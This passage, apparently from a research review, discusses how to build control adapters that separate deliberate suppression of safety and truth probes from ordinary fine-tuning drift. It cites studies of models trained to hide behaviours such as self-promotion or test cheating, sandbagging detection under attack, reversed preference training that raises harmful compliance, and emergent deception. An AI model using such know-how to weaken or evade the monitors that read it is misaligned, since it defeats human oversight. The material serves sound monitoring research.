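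On held-out kinds of XSTest prompts, changes in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.010 for the distilled models and from −0.006 to +0.027 for the chat models. On OR-Bench, which was not used in the fitting, they ranged from −0.015 to +0.042 for the distilled models and from +0.011 to +0.053 for the chat models. Most of the sixteen changes were gains. The XSTest estimates are imprecise because they rest on 450 prompts. For one distilled model, the 95% interval extends down to −0.045, so a loss as large as Duan's median remains possible.

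The probes still worked well even though the models' internal representations had clearly changed. Tsatsos defined a safety direction for each model, running from its average activation on safe prompts to its average on unsafe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30° to 35°, and chat training by 17° to 34°. The size of the rotation was not clearly related to the change in AUROC. By the cos θ rule, the transferred probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models if rotation were the only cause of loss, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weight vector, where it can't affect the score.

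To test whether a 30° turn in the safety direction reflects a change specific to safety, Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Distillation turned these directions by similar amounts, and it turned the prompt-length direction further than the safety direction in all four families. A study that reports a rotated harmfulness direction as a sign of suppression should therefore also show that unrelated directions turned less.

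### When training changes the concept itself

Truth probes show the largest loss. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained model organisms with four hidden behaviours, such as promoting themselves or cheating on coding tests. The models first learned the behaviour from synthetic documents that described it, then learned from sample conversations to hide it. The researchers built the truth probes from the original models, using unrelated factual statements, and tested whether the probes could tell statements about real people, companies and objects from statements about fictional ones.

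| Model | Before training | After the documents | After concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The document stage lowered the probes' AUROC, averaged over the four behaviours, by 0.19 on one model and 0.02 on the other. The second stage reversed about half of the drop on Qwen, so further training can bring a reading back towards its original value.

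The starting point of the training also mattered. Nutter and colleagues trained other adapters for the pre-trained model on the same documents, then added them to the chat model. On Qwen, this cut the loss after the document stage from 0.19 to 0.09.

Some of this loss reflected a change in the models rather than an error in the probe. The documents treated an invented company as real, and the confusion spread to other names. When the researchers gave the Qwen models a choice between "real" and words such as "fictional", the trained models gave "real" an average probability of 55% for Harry Potter, up from 1% in the original. A truth probe that separates real from fictional less clearly in such a model may be reporting the model's beliefs correctly. Benign training could likewise change which requests a model treats as harmful, and a well-matched control would show that change too.

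On Llama, the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.02, but the gap between its average scores for real and made-up entities shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points. AUROC changed little because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, and the ranking mostly stayed the same.

### Why the estimates disagree

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports a median change of about −0.009 over nine LoRA runs on Mistral-7B, a quarter of Duan's figure. The largest drop was 0.047, in a run whose training data included some of the test prompts. The table compares the main estimates.

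| Study | Model | What the training taught | Probe | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions, safety, privacy | Four concepts, six fixed layers | Median −0.037 |
| Bakker and Louizos | Qwen2.5-3B | Refusals | Unsafe prompts, six fixed layers | Mean −0.080 to −0.098 |
| Bakker and Louizos | Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals | Unsafe prompts, six fixed layers | Mean −0.048 to −0.081 |
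| *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* | Mistral-7B | General instructions, safety | Harmful requests, best layer | Median −0.009 |
| Tsatsos | Four models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | Distilled reasoning | Unsafe prompts, best layer | −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Nutter and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Synthetic documents | Truth | −0.19 |
| Nutter and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Synthetic documents | Truth | −0.02 |

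The studies differ in the model, the data behind the probe, the fine-tuning task and the amount of training. Larger models lost less in the two studies that trained models of different sizes in the same way, but Nutter and colleagues' two models also come from different developers. The concept matters within Duan's grid, where the same adapters damaged privacy probes far more than refusal-compliance probes, but Duan disagrees with Bakker and Louizos about refusal-compliance. Damage doesn't rise consistently with the amount of training across the studies, since 256 examples did more harm than 800,000.

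The results may also differ because the studies read the activations differently. Duan and Bakker and Louizos read only the last token, at six layers fixed in advance, and found larger losses on safety probes. Tsatsos and the Mistral study averaged over several tokens at the layer where the probe had worked best, and found small changes. The Mistral study gives some evidence that the choice of layer matters. In its tests of publicly released model updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 at the chosen layer, but fell by up to 0.106 at other layers. When the probe's weights were less tightly constrained during fitting, the largest fall was 0.157.

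Nobody has isolated any of these factors as the cause of the disagreement. Doing so would require starting from one study's setup and changing one factor at a time until the result matches another study's. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* compares its figure with those of Duan and of Bakker and Louizos, and concludes that the difference is unexplained.

### No standard correction to subtract

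Suppose a suppression adapter lowers a probe's AUROC by 0.06, and the researcher, lacking a control, takes the drift from the literature. Subtracting the Mistral figure of 0.009 leaves a targeted loss of 0.051, while subtracting Duan's 0.037 leaves 0.023. A typical loss on Qwen2.5-3B, 0.09, exceeds the whole drop, so using it makes the suppression adapter seem to have strengthened the signal. All three figures come from rank-16 adapters on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, so none is obviously unsuitable.

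Duan tried a more refined alternative, predicting the drift for the case at hand. The predictor uses only what is known before anyone tests the updated model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUROC and the geometry of the base model's activations. It ranks cells fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 on types of update left out of its training. But the best version's predictions were off by 0.024 on average, about two-thirds of the median LoRA loss. That average includes the quantized cells, where there is little change to predict, so the error on fine-tuned models is probably larger. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which monitors to recheck first, and insists on measuring them afterwards.

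Researchers therefore have to measure drift on a control adapter trained on the same model, at the same layer, with the same probe and test prompts. A control reading from layer 12 can't correct a suppression result from layer 20, and drift in a harmfulness probe is weak evidence of drift in a privacy probe. Matching these conditions adds little work, because one trained control adapter can supply readings for every layer and probe in the study once the researcher has run the test prompts through it and saved the activations.

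The published figures are useful for planning. Duan's privacy probes started at about 0.86 and lost up to 0.15 under fine-tuning, which left them as little as 0.2 or so above chance. A suppression adapter can't lower a score like that much further before it reaches chance, so its effect would be hard to see. A researcher who trains one control adapter first can find this problem in time to choose a different probe or layer.

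## Matching the training settings and the size of the change

Training the control adapter more gently than the suppression adapter makes the targeted effect look larger than it is, and training it more harshly makes the effect look smaller. The settings below should therefore be the same in both arms (the control runs and the suppression runs).

| Setting | What a mismatch does |
|---|---|
| Rank | The higher-rank arm can change more directions, but has a smaller multiplier α/r if α stays the same |
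| α | The arm with the larger α makes a larger change with the same two matrices |
| Target modules | The arms change different parts of each layer |
| Initialization | The adapters begin by reading different directions of their input |
| Optimizer and weight decay | One arm may disturb the model more while learning its task equally well |
| Learning rate and schedule | One arm takes larger steps, or is still taking large steps at the end |
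| Batch size | The arm with smaller batches gets more updates from the same examples |
| Examples and epochs | The arm with fewer examples repeats them more often |
| Trained tokens | One arm learns from more text at each update |
| Optimizer steps | One arm has more updates in which to move |
| Loss type | Differences between training methods look like effects of suppression |
| KL penalty (a charge for predicting differently from the base model) | The arm with the penalty stays closer to the base model's outputs |

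### Adapter and optimizer settings

Rank is easy to get wrong because raising it with α fixed gives the adapter more directions but also lowers its multiplier. At α = 32, going from rank 16 to 64 cuts the multiplier from 2 to 0.5. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, varied the rank at α = 32 on two Qwen3 models and found that held-out loss improved up to about rank 64 and then levelled off.

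The best learning rate also depends on the rank. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports a learning-rate search at nine ranks, with α always twice the rank. On a mathematics dataset, the best rate for the Adam optimizer fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512. So giving the control a smaller rank to save memory also changes how close each arm is to its best learning rate.

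A control adapter should use the suppression adapter's learning rate, even if another rate would suit its own data better. The control is meant to show how the suppression adapter would have drifted without the targeted suppression, so it doesn't have to be a good model. This differs from comparisons of training methods, where researchers often tune each method separately to be fair to all of them, as *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) does for LoRA and its newer variants.

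The learning-rate schedule matters most at high learning rates. O'Neill and colleagues compared a constant rate with one that declines along a cosine curve. At a rate of 0.001, the declining schedule gave a lower loss in all six comparisons. At 0.003, the constant-rate runs ended with losses 1.7 to 5.0 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) above those of their best checkpoints, which means that training had become unstable. A control adapter in that state is a poor measure of ordinary drift. O'Neill and colleagues counted a run only if it beat the untrained model's loss on held-out examples, and 970 of their 1,008 planned runs did. The same rule makes sense for control adapters.

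Two optimizers can train a model to do a task equally well but have different side effects. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced AdamW, the usual choice, with a newer optimizer called Muon, the models performed about as well on their tasks but kept more of their general ability to follow instructions on all four datasets.

### Equal examples, unequal tokens and steps

O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples from each of four company datasets, but the number of answer tokens per example differed between datasets by a factor of 18 to 23. Since they scored the models only on answer tokens, the amount of training differed greatly between datasets despite the equal number of examples. The choice of dataset explained 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, while learning rate and batch size explained at most 7% each.

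Suppose both arms have 5,000 examples with 60-token prompts. Answers average 40 tokens in the suppression arm and 400 in the control arm, so one pass trains the suppression adapter on 200,000 answer tokens and the control adapter on 2 million. With 16 examples per batch, both arms take 313 steps. But some training programs fill each batch to a fixed number of tokens. At 10,000 tokens per batch, counting the prompts, the suppression arm takes 50 steps and the control arm takes 230.

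The researcher could equalize the answer tokens by giving the suppression arm ten times as many examples. At 16 examples per batch, that arm would then take 3,125 steps. Examples, tokens and steps can all match only if the answers in both arms are about the same length, so answer length is one criterion for choosing the control's data.

If the lengths can't be matched, it is better to match the number of steps than the number of tokens. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so each step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the loss. The number of steps and the learning rate together therefore limit how far the weights can move. More tokens per step mainly make the direction of each update less noisy.

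Steps on repeated examples also differ from steps on new ones. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes through the same data, held-out loss rose and instruction-following got worse, with no gain in task quality. Both arms should therefore use the same number of distinct examples and the same number of passes.

### The loss and the KL penalty

The loss can't be identical in both arms because only the suppression adapter's loss includes the suppression goal, but every other term can be the same. If the suppression adapter's loss also includes a term for predicting ordinary text or a penalty for diverging from the base model, the control's loss should include it too.

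*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) gives an idea of what a mismatched loss can do. Ten of the study's adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were trained to imitate good answers. Fourteen others were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes one more likely relative to the other. Paul reversed the pairs, so that eight adapters learned to prefer harmful answers and six unhelpful ones.

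On 330 harmful instructions, the models complied 11.2% of the time after imitation, 15.3% after unhelpful DPO and 26.6% after harmful DPO. Harmful DPO raised compliance by 15.4 points relative to the imitation adapters and by 11.3 points relative to the unhelpful DPO adapters, which had the same loss and settings. About a quarter of the 15.4-point increase thus occurred with either kind of reversed DPO. This estimate is rough because the groups are small and training a model to be unhelpful is hardly benign.

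The choice of loss may matter more as training gets longer. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with six different losses on the same tasks, with the same LoRA and optimizer settings. Jailbreaks succeeded about equally often against all the models after 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, but the success rates had spread apart by 200,000 to 400,000. Differences in the training data could also explain the spread, because the preference-based methods also saw unsafe answers as examples to avoid.

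A suppression adapter may well be trained with a KL penalty, which is common when the aim is to change one thing and leave the rest of a model alone. If the control is trained without one, it can drift more freely, and the comparison will understate the suppression. The evidence on how much the penalty helps is mixed. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning increased the models' endorsement of traits such as narcissism at the larger training budgets, while fine-tuning with a KL penalty produced no significant increase. But on the mathematics task, averaged over all amounts of training, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% without it.

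The KL penalty also doesn't necessarily keep the weights close to their original values. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026), rank-32 adapters for image generation changed the weights by 1.55% to 1.57% of their original size under three different losses, one with a KL penalty and one with no penalty. Penalizing the weight change directly reduced it to 0.60%. The phrase "kept the model near its base" can therefore refer to quite different constraints in different studies.

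### Equal settings, unequal change

Matching every setting doesn't guarantee that the two arms change the model by the same amount. The clearest evidence for probes comes from the Mistral-7B experiment in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, in which safety training did more damage than general training. Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim used rank 16, α = 32, a learning rate of 0.0002 and the same target modules throughout, and changed only the data. They prepared 6,400 examples from each of Alpaca (general instructions), HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF (both safety datasets), and trained for 25, 100 and 400 steps.

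The target false-alarm rate was 1%. After 25 steps, the actual rate differed from the target by a typical factor of 1.6 for Alpaca, 10 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 14 for HH-harmless, averaged over many layers. The table below compares these errors on a logarithmic scale.

They also measured how far the average activation on harmless prompts moved at layer 12, where the probe had worked best. They divided the change in each of the 4,096 coordinates by that coordinate's standard deviation and took the length of the resulting vector. A length of 51 means a typical coordinate moved by about 0.8 standard deviations, and a length of 29 means it moved by about 0.45. The cosine in the table measures how closely the shift aligns with the probe's direction.

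| Training data | Steps | Threshold error relative to Alpaca | Length of shift | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 1 | 28.9 | −0.001 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 1 | 17.5 | −0.001 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 1 | 16.1 | −0.003 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 5.79 | 51.2 | 0.041 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 5.63 | 22.3 | 0.035 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 5.48 | 25.1 | 0.046 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 6.45 | 59.0 | 0.059 |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 7.00 | 27.2 | 0.049 |
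| HH-harmless | 400 | 5.39 | 23.3 | 0.057 |

The safety adapters moved the activations further than the Alpaca adapter at every step count. PKU-SafeRLHF gives the cleaner comparison because some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts from the test set.

Both the error and the shift were largest after 25 steps on all three datasets, although Shire and Kim had predicted that the damage would grow with training. A researcher therefore can't assume that a longer control run gives an upper limit on drift.

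The experiment doesn't show whether the safety adapters did more damage because their shifts were longer or because the shifts pointed more towards the probe's direction. The change in the average score is proportional to the shift's length times its cosine with that direction, and safety training increased both. After 25 steps, the PKU-SafeRLHF shift was 1.8 times as long as the Alpaca shift, and its cosine was about 30 times as large. Shire and Kim had planned to test whether safety training gives a larger cosine at a similar length, but the lengths differed too much.

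One comparison across rows suggests that the direction of the shift matters. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF for 100 steps produced a shorter shift than training on Alpaca for 25 steps (22 against 29), but a log-scale error more than three times as large. This is weak evidence because each number comes from a single run, and the lengths describe one layer while the errors average over many.

A suppression adapter probably resembles the safety adapters here, because its training also concerns the concept the probe detects. A control trained on general instructions could therefore understate the suppression adapter's drift, even with identical training settings.

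### Four measures of realized change

A study should report how much each adapter changed the model as well as how it was trained. The cheapest measure is the size of the weight update, which requires no test prompts. For each adapted matrix it is

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, with ΔW = (α/r)BA

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result depends on the goal of training even when the adapter's shape is fixed. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students learned from the same teacher model in different ways. On Qwen3-4B, the total update had a norm of 2.01 when the student wrote the training text and 2.86 when the teacher wrote it and the loss changed too. The adapters also concentrated their updates in the equivalent of two to four directions, out of a possible 16, so equal rank doesn't mean that two adapters use equally many directions.

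Updates of equal size can have very different effects. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that solved 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems before post-training and 64.5% after. Adding random updates to the original model instead, with each matrix's update matched in size to the real one, cut its score to between 4% and 6%. Paul likewise found that harmful and unhelpful DPO, run for the same number of steps, produced updates of identical size that differed only in shape and direction.

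The activation shift is closer to what a probe reads. The researcher runs the same neutral text through the base model and both adapted models, and measures the shift at the probe's layer, as Shire and Kim did. The text should be unrelated to the target concept, or the measure will include the suppression itself. Reporting the shift's total length separately from its component along the probe's direction is helpful. Averaging the shifts over prompts hides changes that cancel out, so the average length of the individual shifts is also worth reporting.

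A third measure compares the models' predictions. If p₀ and p are the probabilities that the base model and the adapted model give to each possible next token, then

KL = Σ p₀ log(p₀/p)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and the researcher averages the result over positions in a text. It is zero when the two models predict identically. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the newly learned task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets, whichever training method produced it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting, so KL accounted for about a quarter of the variation. A larger KL didn't always go with more forgetting.

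A control study should measure KL on the same neutral text in both arms, because the arms learn different tasks. KL compares only outputs, and two models can make similar predictions but have different activations in the layer that a probe reads.

Training loss is the weakest of the four measures for comparing the arms. It depends heavily on the training text, and when the loss types differ, the numbers aren't in the same units. It is still useful for checking that each adapter learned its task and that training stayed stable.

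### Whether to match on realized change

Suppose that after 200 steps the suppression adapter has shifted neutral activations by 50 and the control adapter has shifted them by only 30. The harmfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.80 with the suppression adapter and 0.91 with the control. The researcher then trains the control until its shift also reaches 50, and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.89. The targeted effect is −0.11 when the training settings match and −0.09 when the shifts match.

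The first figure measures the effect of changing only the training goal, and the second shows whether suppression weakens the signal more than a benign change of the same size does.

The second figure is flawed because the size of the shift is itself a result of the training goal. Matching on it is like testing an appetite suppressant by comparing only patients who ate the same amount, which removes the effect the test was meant to measure. Likewise, if a suppression adapter weakens the signal partly by shifting the model further, matching on the size of the shift removes that part of the effect. Matching on the shift along the probe's direction would be even worse, because that shift is nearly the same as the probe's score.

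Selecting individual runs adds another bias. If a researcher trains ten controls and keeps the two with the largest shifts, those two probably had unusual seeds or unstable training, and they no longer represent the control recipe. It is better to train every control run for longer. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses a related method to compare interventions at the same realized change in their intended target. If no step gives exactly that change, it interpolates between the two steps on either side. It reports unintended changes separately.

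The comparison with matched settings should be the main result, because nothing measured after training affects which runs are included. The comparison matched for the size of the change should be reported alongside it. If the effect nearly disappears in that second comparison, suppression training did lower the reading, but a benign change of the same size would have lowered it about as much, so the effect should not be called "targeted".

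### Behavior can change faster than representations

The right amount of training for a comparison also depends on what the researcher measures. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol has several equivalent written forms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped writing the missing forms, but their internal states still represented them as equivalent to the remaining ones. This internal equivalence disappeared only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

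The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η. When successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it moves about ηt in t steps, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. When the updates are random, they partly cancel and the weight moves only about η√t, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/η². Across the three learning rates Luo and colleagues tried, the number of steps scaled as 1/η for the change in behavior and as 1/η² for the loss of representations. This suggests that consistent gradients drive the change in behavior, while accumulated noise drives the loss of representations.

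Changing the number of steps therefore can't correct a mismatched learning rate. A control trained at half the suppression adapter's learning rate would need twice as many steps to match the fast changes, but four times as many to match the slow ones.

Regularization affected only the slow loss of the representations, not how fast the models dropped the missing forms. Weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, made the representations disappear sooner. A pull towards the original weights delayed or prevented the loss. If only one arm uses such a setting, its probe readings may therefore drift differently while its behavior looks normal.

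Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before 100 steps, the model had stopped writing French, and its representations of French began to degrade after that. An English–Turkish model behaved similarly, but in two versions of the larger Qwen2.5-Coder the pattern appeared only in some cases.

All of this training targeted outputs, whereas a suppression adapter targets an internal signal. Its intended effect may therefore appear quickly, while slow drift builds up in both arms. If so, training after suppression is complete adds mostly drift. Some drift is also fast, as Shire and Kim's largest shifts came after only 25 steps. However, Luo and colleagues measured the distinction between prompts, which needn't be damaged by a shift that moves all prompts together.

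### Dose curves for both arms

Drift and suppression may not grow steadily, so comparing the two arms at a single number of steps can mislead. If Vennemeyer and colleagues had stopped at 50,000 tokens, they would have concluded that the choice of loss makes little difference to jailbreaks. A dose curve avoids this problem. The researcher records the target probe, the off-target probes and the measures of realized change in both arms at several points, for instance after 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps.

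Paul's harmful DPO adapters provide such a curve for behavior. Compliance with harmful requests rose almost without exception from 50 to 1,000 steps and then levelled off. Training used only 200 examples, at eight per step, so the longest run went through them 80 times, and the curve mixes the effects of more training and more repetition. A control arm trained without the harmful goal, but with the same number of examples and passes, would show how much of a probe's decline comes from training and repetition together.

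The points on the curve can be checkpoints from one long run or the final checkpoints of separate runs, but both arms should use the same kind. If the learning rate declines over training, a checkpoint at step 100 of a 400-step run has been trained at a higher rate than a finished 100-step run. Separate runs take more compute, but each one produces a complete adapter that someone might use.

The probe readings are worth plotting twice, once against the number of steps and once against a measure of realized change. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) includes plots of the second kind, which show the change in a model's predictions against the size of its weight update. If the suppression runs lie on the same line as the controls in the second plot, they weaken the probe no more than benign training that changes the model by the same amount. If they lie clearly below it, they have an effect that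 the size of the change doesn't explain. The researcher should choose the number of steps for the main comparison before looking at the probe readings, because choosing the point with the widest gap would exaggerate the effect.

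## Choosing what the control adapter learns

After matching the training settings, the researcher must decide what the control adapter should learn. This choice determines which effects S − C removes and which it leaves to be counted as suppression. The table lists six options, from least to most similar to a suppression adapter. "Internal loss" means a training goal computed from the model's activations rather than its predicted text.

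| Control | What it cancels | What it leaves in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained adapter | Faults in the measuring pipeline | All effects of training |
| Random update of equal norm | The effect of disturbing the weights by that amount | All effects of learning from text |
| General instruction data | The effect of learning from any text | Topic, style, narrowness and the suppression goal |
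| Benign data of the same domain and format | Topic and style | The particular prompts and answers, and the suppression goal |
| The same prompts with ordinary answers | Everything except the suppression goal | The goal, with all the side effects of an internal loss |
| The same kind of internal loss on a harmless concept | The act of suppressing something | The choice of harmfulness as the target |

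Any study can include untrained adapters and random updates, since neither requires training. Each of the other four controls needs its own set of training runs. A researcher with money for only two of those four should train one on the same prompts with ordinary answers and the other to suppress a harmless concept.

### Adapters that learn nothing

With an untrained adapter attached, all readings should match the base model's. If they differ, the pipeline has a fault, for instance in the numerical precision or the prompt template, which will also affect the trained adapters.

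For a random update, the researcher fills the adapter with random numbers and scales them until each matrix changes by as much as it did under suppression training. This is a poor measure of generic disturbance because random directions differ from the ones that training finds. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the direction in weight space that most increases Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's preference for misaligned answers, then measured how closely the first step of fine-tuning follows it. The cosine was 0.019 for training on insecure code, 0.023 for ordinary chat and 0.000003 for a random direction. A step on ordinary chat therefore pushed this preference about 8,000 times as hard as a random step of the same size. Training on scrambled text can also push the model in this direction. When Nadaf kept the insecure code but broke the link between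 prompts and answers, the cosine rose to 0.032.

On other measures, a random update has too large an effect. In the school-mathematics test described earlier, random updates of matched size destroyed nearly all of a small model's ability. Even an update that ruins a model may not show how far ordinary training would shift a particular probe's readings.

The same problem arises with activations, where a random vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) therefore uses the difference between a model's activations at two random positions in ordinary chat as its baseline. The model produces such differences itself, so they probably do affect its later layers.

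### Controls too unlike the suppression data

If the suppression adapter trains on short questions about poisons and weapons while the control trains on general instructions, the difference between them includes the effects of the subject and of training repeatedly on one kind of text.

The second effect can be large. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts about a single subject, such as baking cakes, and others had learned to give risky financial advice. The researchers ran 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning through each model before and after it was fine-tuned, and averaged the change in middle-layer activations for each of the first five tokens. When they decoded the cake model's average change into words, they got cooking terms.

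They then gave an AI agent the decoded changes and let it ask the models five questions. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the decoded changes did so for only 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. Training on a wider domain left a weaker trace of this kind, and broad chat training left little or none.

For a probe, the average change from fine-tuning acts like a vector added to every activation. This can alter the detection rate at a fixed threshold but not AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. Only the part of the change that varies from prompt to prompt can affect that ranking. A control adapter trained on general instructions is therefore riskier when the study reports a detection rate than when it reports AUROC.

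The trace seems to come from overfitting. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation along the trace with its value in the original model, all three models they tested got worse at predicting their training text, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text. Because every training example concerned the same subject, the models had learned to predict that subject everywhere.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 training documents and added varying amounts of the general web text used for pretraining. Adding 4,000 texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 added, the agent's average grade was at most 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the general topic. However, the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, where 4,000 texts were enough to remove the trace.

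A researcher who builds a suppression adapter could mix ordinary text into its training data and check that the suppression still works. The control then needs the same text in the same proportion, so that the mixing doesn't add another difference between the two adapters. If someone else built the suppression adapter, the researcher can't change its data, so the control's data has to be equally narrow. Training the control on thousands of short baking questions, for example, would control for the effects of narrow training but not for the effects of the subject.

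Fine-tuning traces can also mislead people who build detectors. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report that a probe for deliberate underperformance trained against the base model flagged about 99% of examples from benign adapters. They also report that probes trained against matched benign adapters mostly failed to generalize to new training runs.

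### Controls that weaken the signal themselves

Choosing benign data close to the suppression data carries the opposite risk, because training on it may also weaken the safety signal. Subtracting the control's effect would then hide part of the suppression. If the control in the earlier worked example had trained on toxicology questions and lowered the probe's score to 0.86 instead of 0.91, the targeted effect would have shrunk from −0.11 to −0.06, although the suppression adapter was the same.

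Even training on unrelated text can make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially lowered the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though by less than training on harmful data. *Safety Offset Learning* describes earlier work in which researchers selected benign examples whose internal representations resemble those of harmful ones, and found that training on them degrades safety. Control data from the same domain as the suppression data may contain many such examples.

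*Safety Offset Learning* studies harmless prompts that a model at first refuses. It pairs them with helpful answers and examines when the model's new willingness to answer extends to harmful requests. Legitimate questions about poisons could easily be among the prompts a model refuses, so the researcher should count how many the base model refuses before training a control on them.

The choice of examples matters even within a single dataset. *DataShield* (2026) scores each benign example by how far it moves a model's internal state towards compliance. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples weakened safety, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones made the models safer than before. Both sets could be described as "1,000 examples of benign instruction data", so that description isn't enough to predict a control's effect. Drawing a random sample before anyone has seen a probe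 reading at least prevents the readings from influencing which examples are chosen.

The format of the training examples also has an effect. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), 100 examples from a cluster of similar list-format questions damaged safety 15.7% more than 100 examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on five benign datasets, two of which had answers of a single letter or word. Models trained on those two sometimes answered safety questions the same way, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A probe or feature applied to the model's answers would be operating on equally strange text.

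Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models generally became less safe during the first two passes through the data and then became safer. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, one 4-billion-parameter model was safer, and the smallest model was less safe. The same control data could therefore make suppression look weaker or stronger depending on the model and when training stopped.

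All of these studies measured how models answer harmful requests, and a model's answers can change while a harmfulness probe still works. Their results therefore can't predict the control's probe readings, but they are a reason to check those readings against the base model's.

### Why no benign data is sure to be neutral

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a part of the weights that handles only safety. If one existed, a researcher could train a control adapter on any text and remove the part of the update that affects safety. They compared the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, with up to 7 billion parameters, before and after the developer's alignment training and extracted the directions that had changed most in each model.

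They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update along the extracted directions. This part produced larger gains in mathematics and larger increases in harmfulness than an equally large part along random directions. The extracted directions strongly affect behavior in general and have no special link to safety.

Removing the directions didn't isolate safety either. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update along the extracted directions. This reduced mathematical ability more than deleting random directions did, but harmfulness fell at about the same rate. When they compared whole updates, those learned from harmful answers overlapped more with those learned from mathematics than with a reversal of the alignment training.

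A harmfulness probe could work despite the overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that carry most of the variation in activations, but a probe needs only one direction, which may carry very little of it. The overlap does mean that learning almost anything can disturb the safety signal, and that nobody has a filter for removing the disturbance afterwards.

A control adapter can still be a good control if it weakens the safety signal. If the suppression adapter trains on the same text, that text weakens its signal too, and the subtraction should remove the effect. The result is wrong when the control's text weakens the signal more than the suppression adapter's own text does. Training both adapters on the same text avoids having to guess which text has the larger effect.

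### Same prompts, ordinary answers

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used such controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a study of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts to misbehave in others. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with acceptable answers, using the same settings and random seed.

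The table gives the average shift for four behaviors. Each shift is the change in the behavior's rate divided by the room left for it to increase. A shift of 25% means that the rate rose a quarter of the way to 100%.

| Behavior | Bad answers | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 43% | −11% |
| Hallucination | 25% | 3% |
| Discrimination | 24% | −1% |
| Sycophancy | 13% | 0% |

For three of the behaviors, the controls barely changed, so the prompts and the training process explain almost none of the increase. However, the base models were deceptive in 40% to 70% of the test cases, and training them on acceptable answers made them more honest. This improvement in the controls accounts for about a fifth of the 54-percentage-point gap in deception between the two arms.

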